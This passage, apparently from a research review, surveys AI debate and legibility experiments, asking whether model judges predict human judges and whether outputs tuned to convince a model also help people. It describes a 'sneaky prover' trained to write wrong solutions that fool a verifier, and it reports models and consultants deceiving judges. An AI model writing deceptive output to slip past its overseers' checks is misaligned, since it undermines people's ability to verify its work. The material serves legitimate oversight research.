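The researchers also had GPT-4o itself and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, judge the claims. With debate, Qwen was right 70.7% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, both statistically indistinguishable from people. Every kind of judge, human or model, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

The size of the gain is less settled. Qwen was 19.0 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, nearly twice the gain for people, because it scored only 51.7% with consultancy. This resembles the reading-comprehension result, in which GPT-4-Turbo scored near chance with a lone consultant and gained about twice as much from debate as people did. If each of the four accuracies for Qwen and people rests on 448 independent verdicts, the margin of error on the difference between their gains is about 9 points, as large as the difference itself. The true margin is wider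 because each person judged several claims. Qwen gained the most of any judge, so GPT-4o's gain was below 19 points and may have been close to the human one.

The models judged the same claims as people but from different transcripts. They asked the debaters and consultants their own questions, so each model verdict followed a new conversation. A difference between a person's verdict and a model's could therefore come from the judge, the questions or chance variation in what GPT-4o wrote.

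It is also doubtful whether debate helped the models compared with no arguments at all. The main comparison includes people's unaided first answers but no unaided answers from the models. A further analysis, which varied the strength of the debaters and consultants, did include them. The researchers write there that Qwen with debate "sometimes even improves" on its unaided accuracy, which suggests that it usually did not. Both models became more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when one argued for the wrong answer. People improved on their own first answers by 7 points, but these results do not establish a similar gain for the models.

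CheckCOVID and the journal articles behind it were public before either model was released, so a judge that had memorised a claim could reach the right verdict whatever the debaters wrote. An unaided baseline would rule this out only if it was close to 50%. Memory alone cannot explain Qwen's scores, which differed by 19 points between the two formats, because a judge that ignored the arguments and answered from memory would score the same in both. GPT-4o raises a further concern because it helped choose the claims, expanded the sources, wrote all the arguments and then judged them.

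Climate claims partly test whether the result holds beyond COVID-19. The model judges received 146 true climate claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time. Accuracy on this set is therefore a poor measure of judging ability. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two topics. The COVID-19 advantage was 10 points, so the 4% figure is presumably for climate.

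### Agreement on single claims

The researchers also compared each human verdict with a GPT-4o verdict on the same claim in the same format. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with people in 67.9% of debates and 52.2% of consultancies.

The researchers tested these agreement figures against 50%, the rate expected from coin-flipping, but two fairly accurate judges will agree more often than that even if their errors are independent. With debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 48.9% of cases (0.701 × 0.698) and both wrong in 9.0% (0.299 × 0.302). Judges who are both wrong also agree, because there are only two possible verdicts, so the expected agreement is about 58%. The observed figure is 10 points higher.

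The accuracies and the agreement rate together determine how often each combination occurred, assuming that they describe the same verdicts:

| With debate, no persona | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 53.9% | 16.2% |
| Person wrong | 15.9% | 14.0% |

GPT-4o was wrong 47% of the time when people were wrong and 23% of the time when they were right. People were therefore more likely to be wrong about a claim if GPT-4o was also wrong about it. But a researcher who used GPT-4o's errors to find the claims that people misjudge after a debate would miss more than half of them, and more than half of the claims flagged this way would be ones that people had judged correctly.

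Even the overlap that exists does not necessarily mean that people and GPT-4o reason alike, because some claims may be harder for everyone. Suppose each judge is right on 90% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Both are then 70% accurate overall. If their errors are independent within each group, they agree on 82% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% in total. Shared difficulty alone could produce nearly all of the observed agreement.

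Agreement between two people would be a better benchmark than either calculation. People who judge different debates about the same claim will also disagree, partly because the debates differ. GPT-4o would predict a person's verdict as well as another person does if two people agreed only 68% of the time under these conditions, but much worse if they agreed 85% of the time. The 448 debates covered at most 121 claims, so many claims had several human verdicts, but the researchers do not report how often people agreed.

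In consultancy, GPT-4o's verdicts did not predict people's. People were right 60.0% of the time and GPT-4o between 51% and 70%, so if their errors were independent, they would agree 50% to 54% of the time. They agreed 52.2% of the time. This result, which accuracy figures alone would not have revealed, weakens the case for using a model without a persona to forecast how a lone persuasive adviser would affect people.

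### Personas

To have GPT-4o imitate the human judges, the researchers gave it a persona for each one, with the person's age, gender, politics, income, ethnicity, education, religion and the kind of place where they grew up. It also included the person's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether masks give real protection. Only the judge saw the persona in one version, while in the other the debaters and consultants saw it too and could tailor their arguments to it.

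With debate, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Both figures are significantly above the 70.1% accuracy of the people the model was imitating. Tailoring the arguments to the persona made little difference, so most of the improvement came from changing the judge's instructions.

The persona prompts also added rules about evidence. They told the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a link, to challenge claims that lacked a citation, and to assess how well each debater had criticised the other's evidence. The prompts for the plain GPT-4o judge had no such rules, although they did ask it to consider how well debaters used their sources. The added rules are a more plausible explanation for better judging than a persona such as a 45-year-old conservative who distrusts vaccines. The study did not test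 a judge with the evidence rules and no persona, so it cannot separate the two effects.

After debates, personas barely changed how often the model judges agreed with people. Agreement was 67.9% without personas and 66.1% with them, a difference of 8 verdicts out of 448. It rose slightly for mainstream judges, from 65.5% to 67.2%, and fell for sceptics, from 70.4% to 64.8%. This result is disappointing given how much the personas revealed. The researchers had matched each person's claims to survey topics the person had answered, so a persona could include the person's opinion on nearly the same question.

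Higher accuracy can make a model a worse stand-in, because the people it stands in for make mistakes. A judge who was always right would agree with these people in exactly 70.1% of debates, more often than either version of GPT-4o did, and yet would never predict a single human error. The same arithmetic as before shows what happened with personas:

| With debate | GPT-4o, no persona | GPT-4o with persona |
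|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 78.5% |
| Agreement with people | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Agreement expected from independent errors | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Both wrong | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Share of human errors that the model repeated | 47% | 29% |

The last column uses the accuracy of the judges whose debaters knew the persona, and the other version gives nearly the same results. With a persona, GPT-4o corrected many of its own mistakes, including ones that people had also made. It repeated 29% of human errors, about the rate expected if its mistakes were only weakly related to people's. As a forecast of human accuracy with debate, its average accuracy was 8 points too high, while the plain GPT-4o judge's was within half a point.

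The researchers present the 78.5% as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced models, a use that doesn't require the judges to resemble people.

In consultancy, personas did bring GPT-4o closer to people. Agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%, at least 9 points higher than if the model's errors were independent of people's. The persona may have given the model the beliefs that affect whether a particular person finds a consultant's case plausible. It may also have made the model defer to the consultant more often, as people usually did. People ended up siding with the consultant in 73% of consultancies (84% when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong). Always predicting that a person would side with the consultant would therefore have been correct 73% of the time, more often than the persona judge was.

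One published transcript suggests that giving GPT-4o a sceptic's beliefs did not make it question claims as a sceptic would. Playing a sceptic, it judged the false claim that an early COVID-19 vaccine candidate had produced little increase in neutralising antibodies. The consultant defending the claim admitted that antibody levels had reached 1.9 to 4.6 times those of recovered patients. GPT-4o twice asked why that counted as little and requested benchmarks from other vaccines. The consultant then cited a vaccine with 3.8 times the level of recovered patients as an example of a stronger response, although 3.8 lies within the first vaccine's range. GPT-4o accepted the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, comparing the vaccines was a telling check that the judge failed to carry out. The human judges in the published examples asked looser questions and talked about their own lives, so they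 would probably go wrong in other ways.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

A persona describes what a person believes, but the model still has to infer how that person reads an argument. Fine-tuning a model to predict people's verdicts could teach this directly. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 569 samples from debates that people had judged. Training on the correct answers made GPT-3.5-Turbo more accurate, while training it to imitate the people's written reasoning seems to have made it less so. Both results concern accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model judges more like people. A drop in accuracy would make the model a better stand-in for human judges if it came from making the same mistakes as people, but new mistakes would make it worse both as a stand-in and as a judge.

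The number of samples is also small for this purpose. At the 12% error rate of the human judges in the main reading-comprehension test, 569 verdicts contain about 68 mistakes from which a model could learn what misleads people. A model could match most of the verdicts just by getting better at finding the truth. People were wrong more often about disputed claims, in 30% of the COVID-19 debates, but 448 sessions still yield only about 134 mistakes, spread over people with very different beliefs.

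Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues ran their debates with model judges, has also pursued this approach. After that study, its researchers said they were working on training their model judges to be better proxies for human ones. They expected to use human judges when aligning a model in practice, and could imagine models taking over only after much more validation. It is unclear whether they have published any results from this training, or any test of whether the trained judges repeat people's mistakes.

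## Debate studies that used only one kind of judge

Most debate experiments have used only people or only models as judges. Estimating how much of a human gain carries over to models from these experiments requires comparing a human gain in one study with a model gain in another, and the two studies usually differ in much more than the judge. Michael and colleagues found that human judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when other people did the arguing, but 2 points less accurate when GPT-4 did. That 12-point difference, with human judges in both cases, is as large as the difference between the human and model gains over consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

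### What can pass for a difference between judges

Differences in task are one source of confusion when comparing these studies, because debate can supply missing evidence only when the debaters have information the judge lacks. If human judges in one study couldn't read the story they were asked about, while model judges in another could see the whole logic puzzle, people would look better at using debate even if both kinds of judge were equally good at it.

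The format that debate is compared with matters just as much. A judge who believes everything scores 50% in ordinary consultancy. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend, so the same judge scores 75% if the system chooses correctly 75% of the time. If debate raised this judge's score to 78%, the gain would be 28 points over ordinary consultancy but 3 points over open consultancy.

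Debaters and judges also vary in skill. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly university debaters, told judges the right answer after each debate and ranked them on a leaderboard. The more accurate half of their judges were right in at least 90% of human debates. Other researchers hired online workers for a few minutes per question.

Separate studies are therefore poor evidence about whether debate helps humans and models by the same amount, but better evidence about whether it helps both. If debate beats a given baseline for people in some studies and for models in others, across different tasks and debaters, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of study design.

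### Studies with human judges

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 14 professional writers argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories from QuALITY. Each argument came with one to three quotes. The 194 judges, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotes and the arguments.

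Accuracy was 62–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the quotes added, and 68–72% with both the quotes and the arguments added, so the quotes helped but the arguments did not. Each range reflects the different ways the researchers chose the wrong answer. In a later survey, about a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers suggested that debate might need counter-arguments, because these writers had worked independently and never answered each other.

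Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that suggestion in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They added a round of counter-arguments, allowed five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of the 32 judges from a pilot. Judges could abstain. After the counter-arguments, they answered correctly 72.2% of the time, answered incorrectly 20.7% of the time and abstained on the rest. With the story and quotes but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers rewarded abstention more strongly, the two conditions had the same ratio of right to wrong answers. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the test appears to have included only 13 judges, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

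Parrish's two papers found no gain from adding arguments when judges already had the quotes and could search the story. These null results do not contradict the large human gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which compared aided judges with judges who had neither the story nor any quotes.

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from their human judges. When humans argued, the judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, the judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

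GPT-4 was poor at both deceiving judges and debating. When defending the wrong answer, GPT-4 consultants fooled human judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). In debates, 35% of what GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. Debate therefore had less deception to correct with GPT-4 than with humans, and GPT-4 debaters supplied less new evidence to correct it.

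The GPT-4 comparison is also imprecise. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 2-point loss has a margin of error of about 12.5 points, even if every verdict was independent. The result is just compatible with a true gain of 10 points, such as Khan and colleagues later found with GPT-4-Turbo debaters. The 12-point difference between human and GPT-4 debaters has an even wider margin, about 16 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters months after the human debates had begun, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

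Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people who already knew which answer a model favoured could catch its mistakes. They told people that the model was right most of the time but not always. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and answered again. Half of them first read arguments GPT-3.5 had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

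| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The 4-point advantage for people who read both arguments was not significant, and its margin of error is at least 6 points. Neither group beat the model, so people would have done as well or better by always accepting its answer. But the arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001 in an exploratory analysis). People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, so they were more likely to avoid its errors.

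The second experiment tested a different aid, a list of points to check written by GPT-4. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in the same fields. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the list. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those without it (p = 0.19). Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong, so access to outside sources did not stop them from deferring to GPT-4.

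In *Confirmation Bias* (the conference version), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) call the one-turn debate preliminary and say the null results apply only to the simple formats they tested. They also re-analysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people may simply have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Such a gain depends on people knowing things the model does not, so it would not carry over to a model judge without that knowledge, and it would shrink for people as models learned more.

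### Studies with model judges

Kenton and colleagues used a far wider range of tasks than anyone had with human judges. They drew 128 questions from each of nine test sets. In three sets, the questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, graduate-level science, and mathematics. The ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

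Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Against direct answering, which is the unaided baseline, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

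Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most informative about oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. On questions about an article that the debate judges could not see, every judge did best when given the article, so debate recovered only part of the missing information.

They then let the AI system choose its answer, and debate's overall advantage over consultancy disappeared. With a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy, and on the other tasks the two formats were about equal. Judges did much better with debate when the system had chosen the wrong answer and somewhat worse when it had chosen the right one. Recchia and colleagues note that this resembles their results with human judges, where seeing arguments for both sides also helped when the model was wrong but did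 no measurable harm when it was right. This is some of the better evidence from separate studies that benefits carry over between human and model judges, because the baselines are similar and the direction of the effect is the same.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* examines where debate's advantage over consultancy comes from. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each. The researchers used the judge's confidence at the end to determine which speech had worked better, then trained the model to produce speeches like it more often. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from Michael's and Khan's experiments.

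The researchers compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions:

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, and each side has read the other's | 77% |

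Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and 7 of those points come from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. At most 2 come from the debaters' replies to each other, and some of that may be due to differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. A researcher who compared debate only with single consultancy could therefore attribute to the exchange a benefit that judges would also get from two separate essays, one for each side.

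Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training the consultants did not raise it. Trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much text. The debaters that won most often with the fine-tuned judge also won most often with GPT-4o, which had no such training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they learned was specific to one judge. Debaters' persuasiveness carried over between the two models, but no people judged these transcripts.

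In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), a proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from the test set ARC-AGI-2. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right or wrong. No information is hidden from the judge, and neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an assigned answer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

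The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions. A judge that approved everything would score poorly, even if most solutions were right. Debate raised the score by 14 points for Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B, 14 for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. A simpler judge prompt improved the consultancy score and reduced the Qwen gain to 7 points. Debate did not raise the score for two other pairs of models.

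Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little. Models checked solutions better than they produced them in all five pairs, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, though, and the three that gained were also the most capable.

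The judge also had to check the critique. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a program meant to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. On its own, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the program accepted a request for a three-node tree with a total of 3, when the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

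In another debate, the critic correctly noted that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the objection, wrongly claiming that the code treated zero as a special case. Reviewers who read samples of this judge's correct verdicts found that it had done its own checking in 67% of them when it saw only the solution, and in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement. The judges that gained from debate did their own checking in over 90% of cases with a critic present. Zhang and colleagues describe the critic as able to supply a more informative check, which the judge still has to carry out.

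Rebuttals after the critic's first statement changed almost nothing. For the three pairs that gained, verdicts were the same with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. The critic mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions, and one specific objection was usually enough for that. The researchers caution that rebuttals might still be useful when models train on debates.

### The studies side by side

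| Study | Judge | Task | Compared with | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | Stories, with 90 seconds to search them | Story and quotes | −1.6 to −4.6 points |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Stories, with 5 minutes to search them | Story and quotes | −2.0 to −2.6 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Hidden stories | Consultancy | +10 points |
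| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Hidden stories | Consultancy | −2 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | People | Law, medicine, Lojban | Chat with the model | +4 points, not significant |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models | Three tasks with a hidden article | Consultancy; direct answering | Positive; positive except for the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four models (one on images) | Six tasks with nothing hidden | Consultancy; direct answering | Positive; mixed |
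| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden stories | Single consultancy; double consultancy | +9 points; +2 points |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Five models | Code and logic, nothing hidden | Open consultancy | +7 to +16 points of macro-F1 for three judges, about 0 for two |

The baseline explains much of the spread in gains. For both human and model judges, most of the large gains are over consultancy with an assigned answer. Against stronger baselines, the human gains and most of the model gains are small or negative. The exception is the May 2026 results, which come from the most recent models in the table.

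Human and model judges also seem to gain similarly little from replies. Parrish's human judges did no better after reading counter-arguments. Kenton's model judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and the two later model studies found the same. However, Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after one round. Another round might have corrected some of these mistakes, but nobody tested this.

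### Are model judges held back by unfamiliarity?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that results from model judges understate debate's value because judging a debate is less familiar to models than answering a question. If so, people should gain more from debate than models do, since people have a lifetime of practice hearing both sides of a dispute.

Practice at weighing arguments does not guarantee a gain from debate, since Parrish's human judges had it and gained nothing. But the studies that found no gain for people are a weak test of the hypothesis, which compares debate with direct answering. Their comparison groups had help: Parrish's had quotes and the story, and Recchia's could question a model that was usually right. In the COVID-19 debates, where people did start from an unaided answer, they improved by 7 points. Carro and colleagues found that debate without a hidden text helped people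 but not most models. This could be because the models are less used to weighing arguments, but their high starting accuracy could explain it equally well.

The hypothesis also implies that practice should help model judges. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges six worked examples and saw no significant improvement, whereas Khan and colleagues saw a gain of about 6 points from up to four examples. Fine-tuning on human verdicts made GPT-4-Turbo more accurate with both debate and consultancy. The fine-tuned judge scored 77% with debate and 68% with single consultancy, while the ordinary version scored 76% and 54% in Khan's experiment. The debaters were different, so the comparison is rough, but training seems to have helped most where the judge heard only one side. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 22 points to 9, close to the 10 points that Michael and Khan each found for people.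 Results from the untrained model therefore overstated how much debate helps people compared with consultancy. Kenton's hypothesis is about the comparison with answering directly, but nobody reported how the fine-tuned judge did when answering directly.

The best support for the hypothesis comes from the weak judges in the May 2026 study. They could check a solution shown alone but often stopped checking once a critic spoke, which looks like a model mishandling an unfamiliar kind of input. But the critics were no better than these judges at spotting wrong solutions, so more checking might not have raised the judges' scores. The stronger judges gained from debate without special training, which suggests that more capable models can overcome unfamiliarity, if it is a real obstacle.

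### Mathematics, code and science

The human-judge studies in the table cover stories, law, medicine and an invented language. None had people judge debates about mathematics or programming, so they don't test whether results for model judges on these tasks, including the gains on code, carry over to people. The closest human evidence comes from earlier experiments, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that used critiques without a debate. Criticism written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

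Results on code may not extend to mathematics, even for model judges. In pilot debates on olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. This also happened on problems published in the previous few months, so memorised answers are a less likely cause. A critic could expose a real error in the reasoning, and a human or model judge who checked it carefully and rejected the answer would be wrong, even though the error was real, because the final answer was right. Elasky and colleagues propose grading each step instead, so that finding a flaw counts as a correct verdict.

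## Answers tuned to convince a model judge, then shown to people

When researchers tune answers to convince a model judge, people usually find those answers more convincing too, whether or not the answers are correct. People judged more accurately mainly when the tuning also included something that favored correct answers, such as a reward for correctness or an opponent arguing the other side.

Researchers select or train an AI system's outputs so that a model judge scores them highly, and then people judge the results. This is a harder test of carry-over than showing both kinds of judge the same ordinary debates, because tuning favors whatever raises the score, including the model judge's quirks. For example, if a model judge scores answers higher when they contain many numbers, tuning will fill the answers with numbers. People who don't share this quirk will judge no better than before,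 and people who do will accept more wrong answers.

### Sentences chosen to convince a model

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested whether evidence that convinces a model also convinces people. The study used multiple-choice questions from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. For each possible answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence from the passage that would best convince a judge model to choose that answer. The main judges were two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards.

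Some of the programs tried every sentence on the judge and kept the one that worked best. Others had learned to predict the judge's response and chose a sentence without running it. People then answered 100 questions from each collection after seeing one chosen sentence in place of the passage. Five people answered for each pairing of a question and a supported answer. The table shows how often they chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support.

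| Sentence shown | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Chosen by people | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Found by searching on the larger BERT | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
| Found by searching on the smaller BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Predicted to convince the smaller BERT | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

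Sentences chosen to convince BERT swayed people about as much as sentences that other people had chosen to be persuasive. On RACE, they helped right answers only slightly more than wrong ones, multiplying the odds of choosing the supported answer by 2.7 when it was right and by 2.4 when it was wrong. Right answers had a much larger advantage on DREAM, where the odds were multiplied by 4.5 and 1.4 respectively.

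On RACE, people chose the supported answer 42.0% of the time when shown the predicted sentences and 38.4% when shown those found by searching on the same judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes found sentences that influenced BERT for no reason a person would recognise, and that these were hard to predict and so rarely appeared among the predicted sentences. If so, more direct optimisation carried over less well to people. But the 3.6-point gap is only just larger than its margin of error, which is about 3 points even if every response was independent, and there was no such gap on DREAM.

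To see whether the evidence helped people find the right answer, the researchers showed them the sentences for all the possible answers together. With the best set of sentences, people scored 73.2% on RACE, compared with 52.5% with no text and 82.3% with the whole passage. On DREAM they scored 83.8%, compared with 43.3% with no text and 93.0% with the whole passage. Reading about a fifth of the text closed 69% of the gap between no text and the whole passage on RACE, and 81% on DREAM.

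Convincing a judge may have contributed little to this. People scored 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM when shown sentences that a program had picked only for wording similar to the question, ignoring the answers. With sentences from the programs that argued for answers, they scored 65.7% to 73.2% on RACE and 70.0% to 83.8% on DREAM, so some of these programs did better than plain retrieval and some did worse. The larger BERT was better at reading comprehension than the smaller one, but on DREAM people scored 75.0% with its sentences, almost 9 points lower than with the smaller model's. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater success in finding evidence for wrong answers.

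Replacing the passage with selected sentences also had opposite effects on the two kinds of judge. A BERT model trained only on short RACE passages scored 44.1% on long ones when it was given the whole text, and about 50% when it was given only the selected sentences. People did 9 points worse with the selected sentences than with the whole passage. Shortening the text helped the model because it had not been trained on long passages, but people did not have that difficulty.

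### Training solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write mathematics solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They then tested whether the solutions also became easier for people to check. They call this ease of checking legibility. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers.

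Training alternated between the two models over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, half of each, to score the right ones higher. It starts afresh each round, so only its training data changes.
2. The prover writes solutions under one of two instructions. In its helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
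3. The prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join the training data for the next verifier.

Write v for the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role. A solution fits the role if it is right and the prover is helpful, or wrong and the prover is sneaky. The reward is then

- v, if v > 0 and the solution fits the role;
- −v, if v > 0 and it does not fit;
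- −1, if v ≤ 0.

The helpful prover receives a penalty for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifted into different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find errors.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes an example of how the sneaky prover's answers changed over training. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75, but it did the arithmetic correctly.

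### What people made of the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They gave 15,983 verdicts on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and received no feedback. The solutions came from the helpful prover after each round, the model before this training, and a version trained only to get the right answer.

Training for correctness alone produced the most accurate model and the hardest solutions to check. The model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later wrote text that was largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones. The checking also took them longer.

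When the prover was trained to convince the verifier, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, even though the prover solved far more problems. Its improvement was about half of what training for correctness alone had achieved, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

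The size of the human gain depends on the comparison. Training with a verifier cut people's errors by nearly half compared with training for correctness alone. But people were no more accurate than they had been with the starting model, so the verifier only prevented the loss in accuracy that came with correctness-only training. Some of the errors on the correctness-only solutions may also have been reasonable verdicts. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they told people to judge the whole solution. Someone who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right final answer would therefore be counted as wrong.

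Training that made solutions easier for a small verifier model to check also made them easier for people to check. The experiment can't show whether the effect was the same size for both, because the researchers measured how hard the verifier was to fool, but measured people's accuracy and speed. It also doesn't compare the verifier's verdicts with people's on individual solutions.

Two variations suggest that training against a model verifier helps people only under particular conditions. In one, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which was still retrained every round on labelled solutions. The verifier became harder to fool in some respects, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. In the other, the researchers changed the verifier's size. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing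 power behaved similarly during training. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth, the prover padded its solutions with empty phrases and in one case gave a man's age as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover led to good accuracy but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues note that poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both extremes. If they don't, a model judge can be too weak or too strong to stand in for people.

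People caught most of the sneaky solutions, which were wrong answers tuned to fool a model, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. This result comes from an earlier pilot in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month and had a minute for each solution. The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected it. Learning would have made people better over time, so only fatigue could produce a false decline. GPT-4 also rated the soundness of each piece of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, but the worst piece in each solution still scored very low. People were therefore increasingly missing flaws that a larger model could still find.

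The task is narrow because grade-school solutions follow standard patterns and the training needs a known answer for every problem. The two kinds of judge were also weak for different reasons. The verifier was small, whereas most of the contractors could presumably have solved the problems themselves with more time. A clearly laid-out solution helps a hurried reader carry out a check they already know how to do, but it may not help people facing a proof they couldn't follow at any speed.

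### Follow-up work

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows a suggestion from Kirchner and colleagues for avoiding the loss of accuracy that can come with making solutions legible. One model solves the problem, and a second learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Because the solver stays fixed, legibility need not reduce accuracy. The paper reports solutions that look more legible with no loss of accuracy, but leaves tests with people to future work.

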